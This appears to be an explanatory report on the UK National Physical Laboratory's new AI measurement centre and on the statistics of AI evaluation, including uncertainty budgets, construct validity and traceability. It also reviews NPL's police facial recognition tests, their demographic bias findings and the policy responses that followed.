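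The programme of work has three areas:

- developing the measurement science behind AI testing
- helping industry to develop, test and apply assurance methods in real-world settings
- improving coordination, knowledge-sharing and skills across the field.

The three areas follow the contract fairly closely, though its focus on highly capable AI doesn't appear in them. Their emphasis on real-world settings is a useful addition, because the contract calls for NPL to help with new products without specifying where to try them out.

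The list of speakers also leaned towards more specific uses of AI. Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute leads a project on air traffic control, Nandini Chakravorti works on digital technology in manufacturing, and NPL's James Adams works on tests of facial recognition for the police. Jones was the only speaker from an organisation that specialises in the most advanced AI, and none came from a company that develops the leading models. The list is weak evidence about a four-year research programme, but the Centre will probably need those developers' cooperation to study highly capable systems in any depth, because they control access to the models.

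Stacie Hoffmann, who heads the Centre, has a background in technology policy and technical standards rather than laboratory science. Hoffmann was previously head of digital standards at DSIT and oversaw the AI Standards Hub in that role. That experience should help the Centre get its methods into technical standards. The Centre's contact with Adam Leon Smith, who also spoke at its launch and is deputy chair of the UK's national committee on AI standards, should help too.

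Several NPL scientists and managers supply other expertise. Chris Barnes, NPL's head of science for AI, is also a professor at University College London who works on AI and engineering biology. Paul Duncan leads NPL's informatics group and co-chairs a task group on data quality at the BIPM, the international organisation for measurement standards. Ana Alania manages NPL's AI programme. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a government review of AI in 2017, is NPL's strategic adviser on AI.

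Hoffmann is the only one of them whose listed job title mentions the Centre, and Hoffmann also runs an NPL department and the laboratory's strategic growth. The Centre therefore looks more like a programme inside NPL than a separate institute. This lets it start work without hiring a whole new staff, but outsiders may struggle to tell which of NPL's AI research the £10.5 million has paid for.

### From frameworks to protocols

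Both scientific talks on the programme were about "AI measurement protocols". Adams's was called *From frameworks to protocols* and Duncan's *AI measurement protocols in action*.

A framework for AI testing usually consists of general principles. It might tell a hospital to make sure that its chatbot is accurate and treats patients fairly. A measurement protocol is a set of instructions detailed enough for someone else to carry out the same measurement. For the chatbot, it might tell the tester to:

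1. draw 2,000 questions at random from those that real patients have asked
2. put each question to the chatbot five times
3. have two doctors mark every answer without seeing each other's marks
4. report the share of wrong answers, with its uncertainty.

Two laboratories that both follow these instructions can compare their results, and a large disagreement would tell them that something had gone wrong.

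It makes sense for a metrology institute to work on protocols, since the kilogram too now rests on a procedure rather than an object. But the people who built the Kibble balance already knew what mass was, whereas whoever writes a protocol for a medical chatbot has to decide what counts as a wrong answer and whether a harmless mistake should count as much as a dangerous one. If the protocol is badly designed, two laboratories could follow it perfectly and agree on a number that is useless to a hospital.

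Duncan's title suggests that NPL had already tried out at least one protocol by November.

### What has NPL published?

*Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) is an NPL report on metrics and measurement for AI assurance, with Barnes and Duncan among its authors. It summarises the talks and discussions at a meeting on 21 and 22 October 2025, more than five months before the contract began, so it is better seen as part of the preparation than as the Centre's first publication.

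The contract gives NPL until 31 March 2027 to produce the first year's three research outputs. DSIT's notice doesn't define a research output, so a meeting summary might qualify as well as a finished protocol. A protocol would be far more useful, especially if NPL published it with results from more than one laboratory, because assurance firms could then use it and see how closely their results agreed.

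## How can an AI system be measured scientifically?

A tester can measure a chatbot's error rate much as a metrologist measures the mass of a weight. NPL argues in its position paper on metrology institutes and AI that people can't properly trust an AI system's predictions, or trace them to a reference, without a reliable figure for their uncertainty. To produce that figure, a tester has to define the quantity being measured, choose a procedure, list the sources of error, calculate the uncertainty and report the result in enough detail for others to compare their own.

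Defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured, is usually harder than the arithmetic, most of which is decades old and fairly easy. This is because the things people want to know about an AI system, such as whether it is safe or can reason, rarely have an agreed definition.

### Defining the measurand

Even "the accuracy of this medical chatbot" is too vague. Two laboratories would have to agree on which questions count, what makes an answer right, and which version of the chatbot to test on which settings. They would also have to agree on how to count repeated attempts. Say the chatbot has a 60% chance of answering a certain type of question correctly each time, whatever it answered before. Then its chance of being right

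- on a single attempt is 60%
- at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%
- on all three attempts is 0.6³, or about 22%.

Any of these could be the measurand. A programmer who can run three pieces of code and keep the one that works might want the 94% figure. A hospital should probably worry more about the 22%, because patients can't tell which answer is right. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the American metrology institute to consider this kind of reliability as well as accuracy.

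NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two quantities that testers often confuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on exactly those questions, and *generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar ones. A hospital normally wants to know the generalised accuracy, because its patients will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

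The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy also affects the uncertainty. If a chatbot gives the same answers every time, a single run gives its exact benchmark accuracy, but its generalised accuracy remains uncertain because another set of questions might have been harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains unclear whether they differ in generalised accuracy.

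### Does the test measure what it claims to?

A precisely defined measurand can still be the wrong one. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity matters much less for a shop scale, because people agree on what mass is.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, none later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined what it was measuring, chose its questions, scored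 the answers and justified its conclusions.

Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The review left out benchmarks that AI companies publish without going through a conference. Some of the experts' judgements were also difficult, and when two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The figure for contested definitions is therefore quite rough. The 16% is probably more reliable, since it's easy to see whether a paper includes error bars.

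Reusing an exam to test an AI model can result in poor validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would be a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

They also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems written as short stories. A model has to understand the story, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, and a wrong final answer doesn't show where it failed. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but were more cautious about treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning, a claim that needs much more evidence.

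One way to gather such evidence is to compare tests with each other. If a new test really measures medical reasoning, models' scores on it should correlate more closely with their scores on other tests of medical reasoning than with their scores on a spelling test. NPL could organise such comparisons, but it would need doctors to define medical reasoning. Its position paper also says that most metrology institutes lack expertise in the social side of AI and should look for partners.

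### Choosing a procedure

Small details of a test procedure can change the score by several points. In late 2024, government AI institutes from the UK, the US and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K. Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the US score was 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

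The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had used different limits on the length of the model's working and different methods of extracting its final answer. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The UK's was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American score. This may be partly because the UK apparently used different worked examples in its prompts.

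For a reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team refined its prompts and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The British team gave it only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Neither result is a mistake, because they are results for different measurands. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

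The same group of institutes, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for independent testers. The guide recommends that testers refine their prompts on one part of the question set, typically 70–80%, and calculate the final score on questions they haven't looked at. Otherwise they may pick a prompt that scored well through luck. If the scores of twenty equally good prompts varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would on average be almost two points too high.

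The guide builds on a US draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for such tests are "only beginning to emerge".

### Listing the sources of error

Metrologists draw up an "uncertainty budget", which lists everything that could have changed the result of a measurement and by how much. For a chatbot, the list would normally include the choice of questions, the wording of the prompt, random variation between answers, and mistakes in marking.

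*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the sources of variation in a score can matter to very different degrees in different tests. In one analysis, three AI models judged whether each of 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, was safe. Differences involving the judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. The other analysis used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judges because it has an answer key, and differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. A laboratory with money to spare should pay for more judges in the first test and more questions in the second.

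Repeating a measurement reduces some errors but not others, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out for measurement in general. If a chatbot's answers vary at random, asking each question several times averages out much of the variation. But if the judge scoring the answers is too lenient, repeating the test produces the same inflated score with a smaller error bar. Such leniency appeared in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, in which nine countries and international bodies tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools). Two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages.

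The test itself can also be faulty. In the cyber security part of the same exercise, the agents ran into bugs in their test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks in another way, but the bugs may have lowered their scores.

### A worked example

A system answers 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the tester drew the questions independently and at random from the population of interest. The score is 87%. Its standard error, which describes how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another, is

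SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. Here that comes to √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000) = 0.0106, or 1.06 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score:

87% ± 1.96 × 1.06 points = 84.9% to 89.1%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error with every score.

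A rival system scores 88.5% on a separate set of 1,000 questions. By the same formula, its standard error is 1.01 points. The standard error of the difference between them is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(1.063² + 1.009²) = 1.47 points

The rival's lead of 1.5 points is about as large as this standard error, so the test doesn't show which system is better. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.4 to +4.4 points. If the two systems were equally good, a gap of at least 1.5 points in either direction would appear in about 31% of such tests. The tester would need about 7,500 questions for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points.

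So far the budget contains only the choice of questions. Now suppose earlier trials showed that the score also varies with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that this is independent of the choice of questions. The squares add, as they did for the inspector's weights:

combined uncertainty = √(1.06² + 1.5²) = 1.84 points

Doubling this gives an expanded uncertainty of 3.7 points. The tester should report 87.0% ± 3.7 points, or 83.3% to 90.7%. This range is much wider than one that accounts only for the choice of questions.

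The tester could try to reduce the uncertainty by using more questions or more wordings:

| Test | Uncertainty from questions | Uncertainty from wording | Combined | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one wording | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 questions, one wording | 0.34 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 questions, four wordings each | 1.06 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.6 |

All figures are in percentage points. The third test gives a better result than the second, with 4,000 prompts instead of 10,000, because it averages over four wordings. Averaging halves the effect of a single wording, which extra questions can't remove.

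Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Intervals that ignored the choice of AI judge and wording should have contained the reference value 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around a biased result. In two other applications, conventional standard errors were 53–70% too small.

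The 1.5 points for wording is made up, and a real tester would need to estimate it. With four wordings of the MMLU prompt, Messing obtained average scores that ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and led to many cut-off answers. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from under 3% to 70%.

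This depends on how the tester defines the measurand, the quantity being measured. If the measurand is the system's accuracy across all reasonable wordings, the tester has to decide which wordings are reasonable. If a hospital always uses the same wording, the tester can write that wording into the definition and drop the 1.5 points from the uncertainty budget, but the result then applies only to that wording.

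### Related questions and shared questions

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Tests often break this assumption, for instance by asking ten questions about each patient record. A system that misunderstands one record may get all ten wrong, so 1,000 questions about 100 records contain less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. With groups of equal size, the standard error becomes

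SE(grouped) = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With ten questions per record and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.06 to 2.05 points. In real data, the effect can be larger still. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calculated both versions for some of its models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

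Languages can act as groups too. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) found that most standard errors for multilingual systems were between 0.1 and 0.5 points when the list of languages was treated as fixed. When the languages were treated as a sample from a larger set, all the standard errors rose to at least 0.5 points, and many were well above that.

Testing both systems on the *same* questions usually helps. If the set happens to be easy, it raises both scores, and much of that luck cancels out when the tester subtracts one from the other. The formula is

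SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *c* × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *c* is the correlation between the two systems' results on each question. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 1.5-point gap falls from 1.47 to 1.04, which still isn't enough to separate the systems. With 0.8 it falls to 0.66, and the interval for the rival's lead runs from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The same two scores could now justify choosing the rival, at least if wording and marking affect both systems equally.

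A league table of models also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Six models make fifteen pairs, so if all six were equally good and the tester accepted a 5% risk per pair of finding a difference that isn't real, the tester would find 0.75 such differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need to account for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

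Some published rankings are much less certain than they look. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests how well AI agents complete computing tasks. Its published uncertainty intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from the software that connects each model to its tools, none of the sixteen pairs remained clearly separate.

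For some tests, NIST recommends a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models. These estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together, which can give narrower intervals if the method's assumptions hold. NIST tried them on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. Two sets of tasks, one about tables of penguin data and the other about faulty logical arguments, both had average scores of roughly 83%. But on the penguin tasks, the models answered each question more consistently, and scores varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore improve precision more on the penguin tasks, while repeated attempts would help more with the logical arguments.

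### Reporting the result

A bare "87%" is almost impossible to compare with another laboratory's result. A useful report of the worked example might read:

> Version 2.1 of the chatbot, tested on 3 November, answered 87.0% of questions correctly, with an uncertainty of ±3.7 percentage points (coverage factor 2). We drew 1,000 questions at random from the ones that patients sent to the clinic last year and asked the chatbot each question once. Two doctors marked the answers. The uncertainty covers the choice of questions and the wording of the prompt, but not errors in marking.

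The last sentence is particularly important because no tester can quantify everything, and readers who know what is missing can judge whether it matters.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells testers to record which company ran the model, the model's settings, the exact version of the test code and the full text of the answers. The institutes were able to find the cause of Singapore's low GSM8K score because they had kept such records.

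Even national institutes are still learning how to quantify uncertainty in more complicated tests. In its report on the ARIA 0.1 pilot, which combined several types of data about AI systems, NIST says it is still developing ways to capture measurement uncertainty and carry it through the calculations.

### Traceability without a unit

A chatbot's score can't be linked to a unit of medical accuracy or reasoning in the way a greengrocer's scale is linked to the kilogram, because no such unit exists. NPL still wants to apply traceability to AI, by following data and algorithms through a system's life cycle and working out how much confidence each deserves. That would be useful, but traceability in metrology also requires an agreed reference, which a record of where data came from doesn't provide.

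The reference could be a dataset. For example, NPL could keep 5,000 patient questions with answers that a panel of doctors had checked. A testing firm could then do something close to calibration by running several chatbots on both NPL's questions and its own, recording the difference in scores, and using it to correct its later results.

Tracing a measurement back to a standard unit would work best where an AI system estimates something physical. If software estimates blood pressure from a wearable sensor, a laboratory can compare its output with a calibrated pressure gauge, which links the estimate to an ordinary unit of pressure. NPL's proposal for benchmark datasets made from calibrated measurements suits such systems well.

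For other systems, the reference could be a fixed protocol. Metrology already uses this approach for Rockwell hardness. A machine presses a cone or ball into a metal with a set force and measures the depth of the dent. Force and depth have units, but Rockwell hardness has no meaning apart from the procedure. Engineers still find it useful because laboratories that follow the procedure get similar results, and those results help predict how a metal part will wear. A score on a fixed AI test could be useful in the same way, even if no one has settled what intelligence is.

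Comparisons between laboratories can also check their stated uncertainties. If several laboratories test the same system and their results agree to within those uncertainties, the uncertainties are probably realistic, even if the protocol is badly designed. If the results disagree by more than that, at least one laboratory has left a source of uncertainty out of its uncertainty budget, as happened with GSM8K.

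A laboratory can run some checks by itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a "null test", in which researchers compare two samples of answers from the same model. A sound method should find no real difference between them. The earlier method that the paper adapts also used positive controls, which are cases with a known difference that the method ought to detect, roughly as known weights are used to check a scale.

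### Where the analogy breaks

Calibration assumes that a correction found with one object will work for the next. If a scale reads 3 grams too high with a one-kilogram weight, it will also read 3 grams too high with a kilogram of apples. But the firm's questions might be 3 points easier than NPL's for one chatbot and 3 points harder for another, perhaps because the second had less training on that area of medicine. The correction would then be wrong for some of the systems the firm tests later. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, about 10% of the variance came from different questions being hard for different models. Medical laboratories have a similar difficulty when a manufactured reference sample reacts differently from patients' blood, but the problem is likely to be worse for systems as varied as chatbots.

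Test questions can also leak. Once a test is published, its questions and answers may end up in the data that developers use to train new models, which can raise later scores. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example had leaked and the system got all of them right. It would then have answered only 670 of the other 800 correctly, or 83.8%, which is below the interval of 84.9% to 89.1%. The standard error doesn't account for the leak. Bean and colleagues think leaks probably helped to raise scores on GSM8K over the years, since models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions.

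The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes or bias, so they have to trust whoever keeps them. A metrology institute is a reasonable choice because it doesn't sell AI models. Another option is to use a fixed procedure to generate fresh questions for each test. This would be closer to the modern kilogram, which is defined by a physical constant, than to the old cylinder in Sèvres. Generating questions this way is easy for arithmetic but much harder for medical advice, where someone has to establish the right answer to every new question.

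The system itself may also change. Metal weights drift too, but slowly enough that the law allows up to five years between some checks. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and nominally the same model can perform noticeably differently when different companies run it with different settings. The UK government's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, advises public bodies to retest whenever a model changes, but a customer who uses a model over the internet may not know that it has changed.

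Traceability is therefore a realistic aim for a fixed version of a system that does one job with checkable answers. A laboratory can currently do no more than link a claim that a constantly updated chatbot is "safe" to a named protocol, a set of questions and a date.

A laboratory can check whether its test has changed by keeping an exact copy of an openly available model on its own computers and testing it every month alongside the commercial chatbot. If the stored model's score moves by more than the usual random variation, something in the test has probably changed. If only the chatbot's score moves that much, the chatbot has probably changed. Metrologists check a balance in the same way by reweighing a stable object, but a stored file has the advantage that it can't pick up moisture or dirt.

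## How has the National Physical Laboratory tested AI before?

NPL's best-known AI tests are of the facial recognition software that British police use. From 2022 to 2026, NPL tested four products on essentially the same group of volunteers. One product's results differed greatly between ethnic groups, and another product made no mistakes at some settings. NPL scientists also wrote two general guides to building and testing trustworthy AI, and in October 2025 NPL held a meeting about how to measure AI better.

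### Three ways to search for a face

Facial recognition software compares two pictures of faces and gives a score for how similar they are. Police use it in three ways:

- In **live** facial recognition, a camera in the street compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for.
- In **retrospective** facial recognition, an officer takes a still picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and searches a database of people photographed in custody.
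- In **operator-initiated** facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches a database immediately.

NPL measures two rates. The **true match rate** is how often the software finds a person who is in the database. The **false match rate** is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns another person. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the software treats two faces as a match. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

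### The 2023 study

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police used NeoFace, made by the company NEC. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid NPL to test it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies that supply extras, along with some police cadets. In July and August 2022 they joined the crowds walking past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so NPL knew who had passed the camera and when. It later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The watchlist was far larger than any the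 police had used because a smaller one would have produced too few errors to compare.

Police records can't replace this kind of test, because officers never find out about the wanted people whom a live camera misses.

| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian / Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
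| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. This difference was statistically significant.

When NPL also loosened the settings for detecting faces, the true match rate at the default threshold of 0.60 rose to 89% and the false match rate to 0.30%. The false match rate is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist, so Mansfield estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000 it would be 0.30% / 17.8 = 0.017%, or one passer-by in 6,000. An earlier version found only 72% of the people it should have and falsely matched about one in 1,000.

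The 89% may be slightly too high, because NPL adjusted the settings using the same video from which it calculated the score. Police also adjust their systems to suit the location, though.

### Was it fair?

At the default threshold, the true match rate was 91% for Asian volunteers, 89% for White and 86% for Black. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83%, compared with 90% for everyone else. A gap at least that large had a 5.1% probability of arising by chance, just above the conventional limit of 5%, so Mansfield did not count it as statistically significant.

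That mattered because any difference that wasn't statistically significant counted as "equitable" under NPL's criteria. This is a poor rule, since a smaller test is more likely to miss a real difference, and the system is then more likely to count as fair. It would be better to decide in advance how large a gap would matter and then recruit enough volunteers to detect it.

Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42. But most of the young volunteers were cadets who came on the busiest day, when the software recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people. So taller people blocking the camera's view probably caused some of the apparent effect of age.

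With the looser settings, the software falsely matched seven volunteers at 0.60. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were White. If every volunteer in the three groups had been equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance that none of the seven was White would have been about 1.5%. I chose this comparison after seeing the result, so the figure somewhat overstates the evidence of a difference, but seven people are far too few to show that the groups had the same error rate.

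Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" and that police could use settings to reduce them. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing but wanted more oversight. Dadge, in *Facial recognition policing*, argued that accuracy was only one of many issues.

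In live use, the Met later had a lower rate of false alerts than the study predicted. At the 0.60 threshold, 2,067 of its 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The false match rate was 0.0003%, less than one-fiftieth of NPL's estimate for a watchlist of 10,000. The Met's watchlists or its way of counting faces may explain part of the difference.

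### A perfect score on the wrong question

NPL also tested NeoFace on still photographs, using the same volunteers. In retrospective and operator-initiated searches, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. The police's summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported "no demographic performance variation" for either type of search.

That was true of what NPL had measured, which was how often the software found someone who was in the database. NPL hadn't applied a threshold to these searches. Without one, the software always returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the person isn't in the database, so every search for someone who isn't there produces false candidates, whatever the person's ethnicity.

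Mansfield published the scores of the wrong candidates, and they looked much like the false matches in the street. Seventeen volunteers had at least one wrong candidate scoring 0.56 or more, and eleven of those volunteers were Black. A police force that used a threshold would have needed to know that, but it wasn't in the summary.

### The Police National Database

NPL next tested the software used for facial searches of the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a product by the company Cognitec. Police forces across the UK can search the database, which holds about 19 million custody images. They run around 25,000 facial searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

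For NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory reused photographs of 401 of the volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this test database and 3,914 for people who weren't. Without a threshold, the right person came top in all but three of the 3,513 searches. By the method of 2023, the software would have looked almost perfect. This time NPL also measured false matches at several thresholds:

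| Threshold | True match rate | False match rate | False match rate, Black women | False match rate, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, half of them for people in the database. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 finds about 28 more of the 500 people and adds one search with a false match, which seems worthwhile. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 finds eight more people and adds about 12 false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.75 finds only two or three more people and adds 52 false matches, or about 20 for each extra person found.

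NPL's measurements can't determine how many false leads are worth accepting to find one more suspect, and the answer should probably differ between a murder and a shoplifting case.

The burden also falls unevenly. NPL compared true match rates at a threshold of 0.90 and false match rates at 0.80, where the differences were large enough to analyse:

| Group | True match rate at 0.90 | False match rate at 0.80 |
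|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% |
| Women | 92.9% | 3.8% |
| Men | 90.8% | 1.5% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| Aged 12–20 | 90.1% | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 92.1% | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 93.9% | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 91.4% | 0.1% |

Black men had the lowest true match rate but very few false matches, while Black women had by far the most false matches. A single score for "bias against Black people" would have hidden this difference.

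Newspapers reported that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but the White women's rate apparently comes from errors on just one volunteer, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The ratio is also a misleading measure of fairness on its own, because at a threshold of 0.70 it falls to about 5 even though results for Black women are much worse, with 72% of searches for them returning a false match.

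The person most at risk from a wrong match is the one in the database whom the software suggests, rather than the one in the submitted picture. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so NPL pointed out that the demographic mix of the people police search for can affect who is wrongly suggested more than the software's bias does.

The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database. If false matches rose in proportion, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20%. This estimate is very rough, because proportional scaling works best for low rates and the real database contains a different mix of people. But actual police searches probably produce false matches more often than the table shows, perhaps much more often.

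### What the police did with the result

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) revealed that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month.

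NPL's figures are partial evidence of whether the lost leads were useful. On its photographs, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches. If police pictures were as good as NPL's and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, at most about 15% of searches before the change could have contained a true match, and at least 40% would have returned only false matches.

But police pictures are often worse than the ones NPL used. NPL's photographers retook any picture that was out of focus or in which the person's eyes were shut, and they took all the pictures within a day or two of the reference photographs. A blurred picture from a security camera, compared with a ten-year-old custody photograph, might get a low score even when both show the same person. The higher threshold may have removed a lot of true matches as well. To find out, someone would have had to check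 what became of the leads, or repeat the test with bad pictures. In 2023, Mansfield had suggested testing lower-quality images.

The government published the results on 4 December 2025, when it opened a consultation on the law governing facial recognition. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", the news site DIGIT reported.

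The Home Office bought new software and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Police reissued their training and guidance. According to the *Summary*, a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person. NPL had explicitly left human checks out of its tests, so it did not measure whether they reduce that risk.

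The inspectorate reported on 11 November 2026, the day after the Centre's launch. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which drew on the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, and some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The human safeguard was therefore less reliable than the government had suggested. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

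A week earlier, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) had promised a new law and an independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require police to publish their thresholds. In December 2025, the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

### The replacement

NPL tested the new software, made by the company Idemia, on the same photographs. According to NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), pictures of the same person scored from 3,981 to 18,922. In searches for people who weren't in the database, no candidate scored above 3,051. With a threshold in between, such as 3,500, the software made no errors for any group.

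Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a threshold of 7,727, the true match rate was 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. At 2,010, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

Idemia's software still had a much smaller racial gap than the old Cognitec software. At settings where Cognitec's overall false match rate was 2.7%, the rate was 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people. At settings where Idemia's overall rate was 2.0%, it was 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people. NPL tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which the police were using even though version 5.9 was available. A company manager told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that upgrades had significantly reduced the bias.

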